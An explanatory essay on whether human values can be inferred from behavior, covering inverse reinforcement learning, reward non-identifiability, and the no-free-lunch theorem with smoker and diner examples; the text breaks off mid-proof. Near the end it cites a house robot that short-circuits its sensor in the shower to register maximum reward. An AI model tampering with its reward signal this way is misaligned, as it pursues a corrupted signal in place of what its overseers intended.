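# Can human values be inferred from behavior? Non-identifiability and the assumptions value learners need

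## What is being inferred when values are inferred from behavior?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Economists have tried to do the same since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference. AI researchers took up the problem partly because a machine that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they value, and writing one by hand has proved very hard. Evidence from behavior is plentiful, but behavior depends on both what a person values and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result.

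A model can predict someone's choices well and still miss what they value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made this point in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with the example of a smoker who buys a packet of cigarettes every day and says they want to quit. Such smokers are common. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues estimated that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

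One reading is that the person values smoking, all things considered, and talks of quitting because that is what one says to doctors and survey-takers. (VanFrank and colleagues list the wish to give a respectable answer among the possible distortions in their data.) The other is that the person values being rid of cigarettes and fails every day to quit. Both readings predict the same purchase tomorrow, but they call for opposite kinds of help. A friend who believes the first might pick up a packet on the way over, while one who believes the second would bring nicotine patches.

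Governments face the same choice when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warning labels for cigarette packets in 2010, it had to weigh the health gains of people who would smoke less against the enjoyment they would lose. *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) describes how the agency first assumed that lost enjoyment cancels half the gain. Anti-smoking groups objected to any deduction, and an economist hired by the tobacco industry called the figure arbitrary. For the final rule in 2011, the FDA tried a range of assumptions about how much of the lost enjoyment to count, given that smokers may not choose rationally, and the deduction ranged from 10 to 93 percent. Levy and colleagues point out that if smokers are rational and fully informed, a tax that makes them smoke less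 cannot leave them better off.

### Splitting behavior into values and planning

A small model can represent both readings. Researchers usually describe choice over time as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The smoker's model has two states, "smoked yesterday" and "did not smoke yesterday", and two actions, smoke and abstain. A policy specifies what an agent does in every state. The smoker's policy is to smoke whether or not they smoked yesterday.

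A reward function is a numerical score for each situation and action, used to represent what an agent values. Suppose a cigarette earns 2 points on the day, and having smoked yesterday costs some points today in coughing and worry. Points that arrive later count for less, which is called discounting. The standard method multiplies a reward by a fixed factor γ for each day of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 today. The value of following policy π from state s, under reward function R, is then the expected discounted total

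$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action on day t.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases, including false beliefs and impatience. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, mentions both kinds of error in smokers, who may misjudge their ability to quit or give too little weight to consequences far in the future.

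If the person values smoking, the next-day cost might be 1 point. A flawless planner discounts that to 0.9 and smokes, because the pleasure today is worth 2 points. If the person values quitting, the cost might be 3 points. A flawless planner discounts that to 2.7 and abstains. But hyperbolic discounting, a prominent model of human impatience, gives a reward d days away only 1/(1 + d) of its size. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with someone who takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. A smoker who values quitting but plans this way discounts tomorrow's cost to 1.5, which is less than 2, and smokes. Looking a week ahead, the same smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 0.25 and its cost at 0.33, and resolves to have quit by then. When the week is up, the comparison is again 2 against 1.5, and the person smokes.

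Each of these combinations is a planner-reward pair, also called a decomposition of the policy, and $p(R) = \pi$ holds for both. They part company over regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy, measured by a given reward function:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s),$$

with $V_R^{*}$ standing for the value of the best policy. Using γ = 0.9 to score both lives gives the following.

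| | Person values smoking | Person values quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a cigarette today | +2 | +2 |
| Points the day after | −1 | −3 |
| Planner | flawless | hyperbolic impatience |
| Policy | smoke every day | smoke every day |
| Regret of smoking every day | 0 | 7 |
| Regret of never smoking | 11 | 0 |

A helper who talks the person into quitting leaves them 11 points worse off if they valued smoking, while one who keeps them supplied leaves them 7 points worse off if they valued quitting. The helper can't tell from the person's daily purchases which action would be the mistake.

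A well-chosen offer would distinguish these two people. If they had to decide today, irrevocably, whether to have a cigarette a week from now, the one who values quitting would decline and the one who values smoking would accept. But other pairs would remain indistinguishable under that test, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem, some such pair always remains for any reward function.

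### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behavior that is already optimal. Human behavior often isn't, so the learner needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depend on their reward function. The planner is how the smoker actually decides, and the behavioral model is the learner's guess about it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The models in common use are far simpler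 and mostly assume optimal choice, with or without some random error. A learner that assumes optimal choice will conclude from a packet a day that the smoker values smoking. If the learner's model instead includes hyperbolic discounting, the same behavior is compatible with the smoker valuing not smoking.

The assumption that people choose well is older than machine learning. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off. A shopper who takes one basket of goods when another was affordable has shown which they prefer. Our smoker could have spent the money on something else every day, so by this standard they have shown a preference for smoking several thousand times. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that assuming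 people choose well is often an acceptable approximation, but object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail. Behavioral economists have developed this objection at length.

Economists later applied the idea to sequences of decisions, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that literature with IRL and finds that the two fields began independently but converged on similar mathematics.

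To do better than the person it learns from, a machine needs a definition of "better", which is the reason to infer values instead of just copying behavior. Engineers do build systems that copy behavior, a method called imitation learning, but a perfect copy of the smoker would buy cigarettes every day, whatever the smoker wanted. Chess is an easy case because the reward is known in advance, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that trained on this reward by playing themselves surpassed the best human players. There is no reason to expect that from programs that copy human games, blunders included.

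The other advantage is that a reward function still applies in situations where nobody has yet acted. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behavior gives almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They also report the largest published application of IRL that they know of, a model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The routes it recommends scored 16 to 24 percent better on a global measure of route quality.

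How accurately an inferred reward must capture what the demonstrator really wanted depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that if the reward is used only to improve imitation, it need not match what the demonstrator wanted as long as the imitation improves. Such a reward is good enough for a route planner on most trips, but a machine that has to choose between nicotine patches and cigarettes for a smoker needs one that matches what the smoker really wants.

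### What unlimited data would leave open

A learner that has watched the smoker for three days may infer the wrong values because it has seen too little, and more observation would fix that. Identifiability is a separate issue. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow the candidates to a set. For example, if the data show only that two numbers add up to ten, more of the same data will not determine either number.

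Behavior can fail to determine a reward function even under quite generous conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward, as Russell had pointed out in 1998. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several reward functions often fit equally well "even in the infinite-data limit", and the kinds of data they study include comparisons between possible courses of action. Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the person's entire policy. Such a learner can already predict every action perfectly, so a larger dataset or a faster computer would not tell it anything more about the person's values.

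Three ambiguities hide under this one word, and they differ a good deal in how much they matter.

- Reward functions can differ only in scale or by a constant, as when Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, convert the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which changes the units and nothing that an optimal agent would do.
- Reward functions can differ in substance and still make the same behavior best, as with two contented smokers whose next-day costs are 1 point and half a point, and who would act differently only if cigarettes became less enjoyable.
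- Different mixtures of values and irrationality can produce the same behavior, as with the person who wants to smoke and the person who wants to quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann added the mixtures to Amin and Singh's list. They consider the mixtures the worst of the three items because observing the person in more environments may not resolve them.

To settle on one mixture, a learner needs what they call a normative assumption, one that favors one planner-reward pair over another even though both predict the same behavior. Many other assumptions about smokers are factual, such as whether they know the health risks. That question was part of the FDA dispute, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi, whom tobacco companies paid to comment, argued that people know the risks and may even overestimate them. But even if everyone agreed on what smokers know and on what they will do in every circumstance,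 that would not settle whether the purchase or the regret better expresses what a smoker values. The 7 points of regret in the table already rest on a normative assumption, because they treat the smoker's steep impatience as a fault of planning. An economist who counted that impatience as part of what the smoker wants would call each day's cigarette the right choice for that day, and would forecast the same sales.

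People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes from behavior. Their judgments often agree. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

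## How much can be recovered if we know how rationally a person chooses?

Inferring a person's values is easiest when we already know how they turn values into choices and only the reward function is unknown. But even if we correctly assume that the person always acts optimally, or errs according to a known formula, many reward functions fit whatever they do.

### Rewards that fit optimal behavior

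The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that this reward fits any behavior. If nothing is rewarded, every policy is equally good, including the one the person follows.

Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy optimal, for rewards that depend only on the state. In the form in which Amin and Singh restate it, the condition is that for every action a,

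$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for the observed policy. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The condition means that taking any other action for one step and then returning to the policy must never lead, on average, to a state with a higher value.

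Suppose the daily smoker gets $r_S$ points for each day that follows a day of smoking and $r_N$ points for each day that doesn't. Smoking every day is optimal whenever $r_S \ge r_N$, so the pairs $(r_S, r_N)$ = (1, 0), (1000, 0) and (0, 0) are all consistent with the smoker's behavior.

Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit the behavior by taking the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so they need not outperform the alternatives by any margin, and Ramachandran and Amir showed that the rule amounts to assuming in advance that few things carry much reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find no general consensus on how to choose, and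 propose preferring rewards that rarely change over time or that depend on few features. Every such rule is an assumption about what people tend to value, and the observed behavior can't confirm it because all the candidate rewards fit that behavior.

### Moving reward from one day to another

A designer can exclude the zero reward by hand. It is harder to exclude rewards that differ only in when the points arrive. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

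$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best. Over a whole life the extra payments cancel, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it gives back, suitably discounted, on leaving:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

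Only the potential of the starting state remains. Since no policy can change where the agent starts, every policy gains or loses the same amount.

The smoker who values smoking gains 2 points from a cigarette and loses 1 point the next day, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 0 for "did not smoke yesterday" and −1 for "smoked yesterday".

| Yesterday | Today | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
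| did not smoke | abstain | 0 | 0 |
| did not smoke | smoke | 2 | 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 |
| smoked | abstain | −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| smoked | smoke | 1 | 1 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.1 |

The shaped reward describes a different person, who gets only 1.1 points from a cigarette but suffers no ill effects the next day. Yet the two people rank all plans the same way. For someone who smoked yesterday, smoking every day from now on is worth 10 points under the original reward, and never smoking again is worth −1. Under the shaped reward, these plans are worth 11 and 0, so smoking is better by 11 points under both rewards.

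### What mistakes give away

Few people do exactly the same thing every day. The most common way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a today and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. For the smoker in the table, smoking is worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 points more than abstaining on any day. With β = 1, the odds of smoking are $e^{1.1}$, about 3 to 1, so the person smokes on 75 percent of days.

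An observer who knows β can calculate from the 75 percent that the person values smoking 1.1 points more than not smoking. If the person chose flawlessly and smoked every day, the observer would learn only that smoking was worth at least as much to them as not smoking. A person who makes mistakes at a known rate is therefore more informative than one who makes none, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on the size of the difference in reward. The observer can also rule out the zero reward, since it would make the person smoke on half of all days.

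But the observer can recover only the 1.1, which is the pleasure of a cigarette minus 0.9 times the next day's cost. Both rewards in the table produce this number.

Cao and colleagues proved the general version for a closely related model, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Assign any value v(s) to each state, however arbitrary, and exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy:

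$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where λ is the weight of the bonus. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, and that leaves n free. The smoker has four rewards and two observable percentages, so two numbers stay open. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular IRL methods in effect give every state the same value. Such methods treat the person as someone who never looks ahead, which is an odd thing to assume about a smoker who worries about tomorrow's cough.

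### Watching the same person elsewhere

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability, which nothing can remove, covers the choice of units, the addition of a constant, and the zero reward. They argue that the learner should ignore it. An algorithm guaranteed to recognize a person with zero reward would have to misjudge others, because someone who cares about nothing may behave exactly like someone who cares about something. Experimental unidentifiability covers the rest of the ambiguity, which arises because several candidate rewards could all produce the behavior seen so far. Better experiments can remove it by changing the person's surroundings so that the candidates lead to different behavior.

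Suppose a new filter spares smokers the ill effects half the time. The expected cost of a cigarette falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the margin rises from 1.1 to 1.55, and the original smoker now smokes on 82 percent of days. The person with the shaped reward has no ill effects to avoid and stays at 75 percent. An observer who has seen both environments has two equations,

$$\text{pleasure} - 0.9 \times \text{cost} = 1.1, \qquad \text{pleasure} - 0.45 \times \text{cost} = 1.55,$$

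and can solve them for a pleasure of 2 and a cost of 1. Cao and colleagues proved that this works generally for their noisy agents. Two sufficiently different environments, or the same environment under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

A learner that can design its own experiments needs very few of them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a human who brings the same unknown personal reward to every task, to which the learner adds a known reward. The method is a binary search. In the smoker example, the learner offers a payment for abstaining, then offers less next time if the person accepts and more if they refuse. Each trial halves the range of possible answers, so ten trials shrink an interval of 2 points to about 0.002.

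If somebody else picks the tasks, the learner may never determine the reward, because the same task could come up every day. But then copying the human is good enough. For when new tasks do arrive, Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, where d is how many unknown numbers the reward contains and a mistake means losing more than ε points.

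These strong guarantees require strong conditions. The human must act optimally in every task, keep the same personal reward throughout, and understand each new environment. If a smoker who has just bought the filter doesn't know how well it works, the jump to 82 percent won't happen and the observer will solve the wrong equations.

### What economists fix in advance

Economists can rarely rearrange people's lives to see how they respond, so they rely on assumptions instead. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person's choices depend on the reward function, the discount factor, and beliefs about what each action leads to. Even the smoker example has nine unknown numbers (four rewards, one discount factor and four probabilities) and only two observed percentages. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone can't separate rewards, discounting and beliefs, and Thierry Magnac and David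 Thesmar worked out in 2002 what an economist has to assume.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates their result. Once beliefs and the discount factor are fixed, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping. To remove this ambiguity, economists assume they know the reward of one action in each state, which Kang calls the anchor action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given. Choice probabilities give the differences in value between each action and the anchor, the anchor's known reward then fixes the value of every state, and the other rewards follow by subtraction.

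Researchers disagree about how much the anchor assumes. Kang describes it as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The smoker example supports Rawat and Rust's concern. An economist who sets the reward of abstaining to zero in both states will recover the shaped reward, in which each cigarette is worth 1.1 points and has no ill effects. That reward fits the smoker's choices perfectly, but it predicts that the filter will make no difference. Kang's description holds for behavior in one environment, but the anchor becomes a substantive claim about the person when the recovered reward is used in another.

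Economists also often take the discount factor as known, although Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that data can determine it if the rewards satisfy certain restrictions and people's beliefs are accurate. Economists usually assume that beliefs are accurate, meaning that people expect each consequence as often as it in fact occurs, and call this assumption rational expectations. When the reward is obvious, researchers can use it to infer beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues (2025), also in Rawat and Rust's survey, inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve, on the reasonable premise that players want to win the game.

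Without such a premise, different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same behavior. A smoker who expects ill effects after every cigarette and values them at -1 point each time behaves just like one who expects them after half of all cigarettes and values them at -2.

Bets don't measure beliefs separately from values, because the odds a person accepts depend both on how likely they think an event is and on how much the money would be worth to them if it happened. Suppose two smokers are waiting for the results of lung scans, and someone offers each a bet that pays if the scan finds disease. One thinks the chance is one in five, and would get half as much out of the money if ill. The other thinks the chance is one in nine, and would enjoy the money equally either way. Halving the first smoker's odds of 1 to 4 to account for the lower value of the money gives 1 to 8, the same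 as the second smoker's odds, so the two will accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

Economists call the first smoker's utility state-dependent because the same prize is worth more in one state of the world than in another. Expected utility is a sum of terms p(s)·u(x, s), the probability of a state times the utility of getting x in it. Only these products affect choice, so choices stay the same if we divide a state's utilities by a positive factor, multiply its probability by the same factor, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. To infer a person's beliefs from their bets, an economist has to assume that money is equally useful to them in sickness and in health, and the bets can't test that assumption.

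### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate classify the standard behavioral models by what each leaves undetermined about the reward function. Besides potential shaping, they identify a second kind of change that can't be detected from the data, called redistribution. It raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the action's average reward the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

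| What the learner sees | What stays open | What it can still work out for the same environment and discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational choices, or choices with a bonus for randomness | potential shaping and redistribution | how the person would rank all policies |
| Every optimal action in each state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank |
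| Only some of the optimal actions | more than that | not even the full set of best policies |

So if the model of how the person chooses is right and nothing changes after learning, the ambiguity of noisy choice is harmless. Any reward that fits the person's choices will rank all policies correctly, so a helper could use it to choose the best available plan even if the best plan overall were unavailable.

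The guarantee fails once the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means little regret from using one in place of the other. They prove that, however small the change, some pairs of rewards that fit the original behavior are at distance 1 in the new setting.

This is possible because reward can be redistributed between outcomes without changing the average. Suppose smoking leads to a bad morning exactly half the time. Adding 1,000 points to bad mornings after smoking and taking 1,000 from good ones does not change the average, so none of the smoker's choices will reveal it. If the chance of a bad morning then rises to 51 percent, the same change adds an average of 20 points per cigarette, which outweighs everything else. Hardly anyone has preferences like that, and a learner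 that could rule them out in advance would do much better than the worst case, but it could not rule them out by watching the smoker.

Two reward functions that lead to the same choices at one discount factor can lead to different choices at another. For example, a person might gain 2 points from a cigarette and lose 3 the next day. At γ = 0.9, shaping can turn this into an equivalent reward of 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 points per cigarette with no later effects, and abstaining is better under both rewards. At γ = 0.5, smoking is better under the original reward, by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points, but abstaining is still better under the shaped one.

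This is a problem for anyone who wants to help impatient people. Most IRL methods assume a fixed discount factor, although Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research that finds hyperbolic discounting closer to how people behave. Suppose a learner has the correct planner for a hyperbolic smoker, who counts tomorrow's harm at half. If smoking brings 2 points of pleasure today and 3 of harm tomorrow, the smoker values it at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and at β = 1 they smoke on 62 percent of days. Someone who gets 0.5 points of pleasure and no harm smokes just as often. But scored at γ = 0.9, the first person would be better off quitting and the second better off smoking. Even with unlimited data from this environment, the learner can't tell which of them would benefit from quitting.

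Some predictions can still be made. A tax that takes half a point off every cigarette lowers the margin from 1.1 to 0.6 for both the original smoker and the person with the shaped reward, so an economist can forecast its effect on smoking without knowing which reward is the real one. Rawat and Rust report recent work that identifies classes of such predictions.

Engineers have also tried to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A controller trained only to imitate failed completely, while a reward learned by adversarial IRL allowed the robot to develop a new way of crawling. Kang lists what that method needs to recover the true reward: rewards that depend only on the state, an environment without chance, enough connections between states, and training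 that reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity comes back. A simulated robot can come close to meeting them, but a smoker fails at least the first, because the pleasure lies in the act of smoking.

When a learner can't narrow the set of candidates further, it can choose an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Suppose it knows that the smoker's margin is 1.1 and that the next-day cost is between 0 and 1 point, and it must decide whether to buy the filter for 0.2 points per cigarette. If the cost is 0, buying wastes 0.2 points. If the cost is 1, the filter would save 0.45 points, so not buying loses 0.25 after subtracting the filter's price. Buying therefore has the smaller worst-case loss. But the learner can't get the range of 0 to 1 from the smoker's behavior, and if the upper limit were 0.8, not buying would have the smaller worst-case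 loss.

The analysis so far assumes the formula for noisy choice, which has more than one interpretation. The smoker with the 1.1-point margin doesn't smoke on a quarter of days. Economists usually attribute this to temporary circumstances that the person can see and the observer can't, which made abstaining the right choice on those days. In the interpretation common in machine learning, the person values variety itself. Other IRL researchers treat those days as errors. Kang proves that the economists' interpretation and the variety interpretation produce identical data under matching assumptions, and in the smoker's case the error interpretation gives the same 75 percent chance of smoking. But a reminder to buy cigarettes would help a smoker who had forgotten to, and wouldn't help one who abstained because of a sore throat.

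## Why can values and rationality not be inferred together from behavior alone?

Every method in the last section assumed a rule for how the person chooses, such as flawless choice or choice with a known amount of noise. With real people, nobody knows the rule. Mistakes leave traces in behavior, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these aren't enough to infer both the rule and the values without further assumptions. If the rule is free to vary, any reward function can fit any pattern of behavior.

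### The setting and the theorem

Their setting favors the learner, which knows the environment and the person's entire policy. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy covers situations like being offered cake after a week of headaches. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, and the learner must pick the right pair from the compatible ones.

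The planner can be any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It may return the best policy for the reward, the worst one, or the same policy for every reward.

Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

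Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial. For the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function R it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. The second part only states what it means for p to be able to produce π.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a diner must choose between cake and salad, and only two reward functions are possible. Either cake is worth 1 and salad −1, or the reverse. A planner assigns a choice to each reward function, so there are four possible planners.

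| Planner | Choice if cake is worth more | Choice if salad is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| maximizer | cake | salad |
| minimizer | salad | cake |
| always cake | cake | cake |
| always salad | salad | salad |

The diner takes cake. This rules out the planner that always takes salad, but it rules out neither reward function. The diner may be a maximizer for whom cake is worth more, a minimizer for whom salad is worth more, or someone who always takes cake regardless of which is worth more. Each reward function is therefore compatible with two planners, so counting planners doesn't favor either one. In general, with n candidate reward functions and m policies, there are $m^n$ planners, and for each reward function exactly $m^{n-1}$ of them produce the observed policy.

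### Why more environments do not help

The filter experiment in the last section put the smoker's pleasure at 2 points and the next-day cost at 1, but it took for granted that the smoker leans toward better options. Suppose the smoker leans toward worse options to the same degree, which means β = −1 in place of β = 1. The two equations become

$$\text{pleasure} - 0.9 \times \text{cost} = -1.1, \qquad \text{pleasure} - 0.45 \times \text{cost} = -1.55,$$

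and their solution is a pleasure of −2 and a cost of −1. This smoker finds every cigarette unpleasant, enjoys the cough the next morning, and smokes out of a general tendency to do what they like least. They too smoke on 75 percent of days without the filter and 82 percent with it. A third environment wouldn't separate the two smokers, and neither would a hundredth, because their behavior agrees everywhere.

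Amin and Singh could guarantee that well-chosen experiments identify the reward because they assumed an agent that always behaves optimally. Without that assumption the guarantee doesn't hold, even for a person who plans consistently. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) restated the theorem for planners that receive a description of the environment along with the reward function. The trivial proof still works, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return whatever the person does in each environment. Such a planner seems too flexible, so they also required that people plan in the same way in similar environments. But someone who maximizes a reward r in every environment behaves exactly like someone who minimizes −r in every environment, and since each of them always plans in the same way, the requirement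 rules out neither.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts impossibility results by what causes the difficulty. Some problems are hard because many candidate explanations fit a finite amount of experience, and more data can help with these. Others are hard because different causes produce identical data, so information is lost before the learner sees anything. The paper places the limits on inferring preferences in this second group and lists them as proven.

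### Explaining a taste for cake

The proof of Theorem 1 works for any reward function and doesn't single one out. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three specific pairs, the degenerate pairs, which anyone can build mechanically from a person's policy alone. Suppose the diner faces cake and salad at every lunch and always picks cake.

The simplest pair combines a reward of zero for everything with the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, which returns the policy π for any reward function. On this account, the diner values nothing and eats cake automatically.

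Another pair puts everything into the reward function. Define

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so that the diner gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do. Combine this with the greedy planner $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Now the diner wants cake for its own sake at every lunch, and always gets exactly what they want. Although the greedy planner never looks ahead, here it makes no mistakes, since no other policy could earn more than a point each time.

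The last of the three negates both the reward and the planner. The reward is $-R_\pi$, so cake is worth −1 and salad 0, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this account, the diner hates cake and always chooses the option they like least.

Negation works on any pair, including the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Apply it to the negated reward function, and the two minus signs cancel:

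$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose cake actually gives the diner 0.4 points of pleasure at lunch, while salad gives 0.6 points of feeling well the next day. The diner is impatient and counts tomorrow at half, so the diner compares 0.4 with 0.3 and takes the cake. In the negated version, cake gives −0.4 points at lunch and salad gives −0.6 the next day. This diner also counts tomorrow at half but picks the option with the lower discounted value, so the diner compares −0.4 with −0.3 and again takes the cake.

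| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the diner chooses | Regret per lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| habit | 0 | 0 | cake regardless of reward | 0 |
| cake for its own sake | 1 | 0 | highest immediate reward | 0 |
| perversity | −1 | 0 | lowest immediate reward | 1 |
| impatience | 0.4 | 0.6, a day later | counts tomorrow at half, takes the better | 0.2 |
| impatience, negated | −0.4 | −0.6, a day later | counts tomorrow at half, takes the worse | 0 |

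The last column shows the score of the diner's choice when both days count equally. A helper who also counts them equally would offer the impatient diner salad, but would offer cake if the negated version were true. So a learner can model the diner's impatience correctly, including the factor of one half, and still give the opposite of the right advice.

The online essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same construction as $R_\pi$ to argue that any behavior maximizes some utility function. One of its examples is a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximizes a function that awards a point for each twitch, though few people would say it prefers to twitch. The claim that someone is fully rational therefore rules out no behavior unless one also specifies what they might value.

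Rawat and Rust give the corresponding result for noisy choice. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability, the model fits behavior perfectly. For the smoker who smokes on 75 percent of days, this gives −0.29 points for smoking and −1.39 for abstaining. The difference is the same 1.1 as before, so these rewards only restate the percentages as points.

Hardly anyone would believe that the diner values nothing or hates cake, but the diner's behavior can't be their reason, because all five explanations predict it equally well. Some rival explanations are also believable. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Presumably the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. An observer who allows only for random error can't rule out that the student overestimated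 the work and wanted to finish even later.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

Ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same advice, as with potential shaping when nothing changes after learning. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is far more dangerous because the candidates always include both R and −R, which rank all policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a helper has to act without knowing which reward function is right. Whatever policy π it follows from a state s, its worst-case regret satisfies

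$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

The maximum on the right is the most that any policy could lose under any reward function, so even the most cautious policy could lose at least half that much.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. That reward may be false, but it could also be genuine and the reward for baking cakes false. If any fault is possible, the robot has no basis for choosing between the two activities. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behavior as the faulty signal, a distorted version of the best policy for what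 the person values.

The proof needs only the negated reward function. Under −R, a policy's value is minus its value under R, and the best attainable value is minus the worst attainable under R. Adding the two regrets gives

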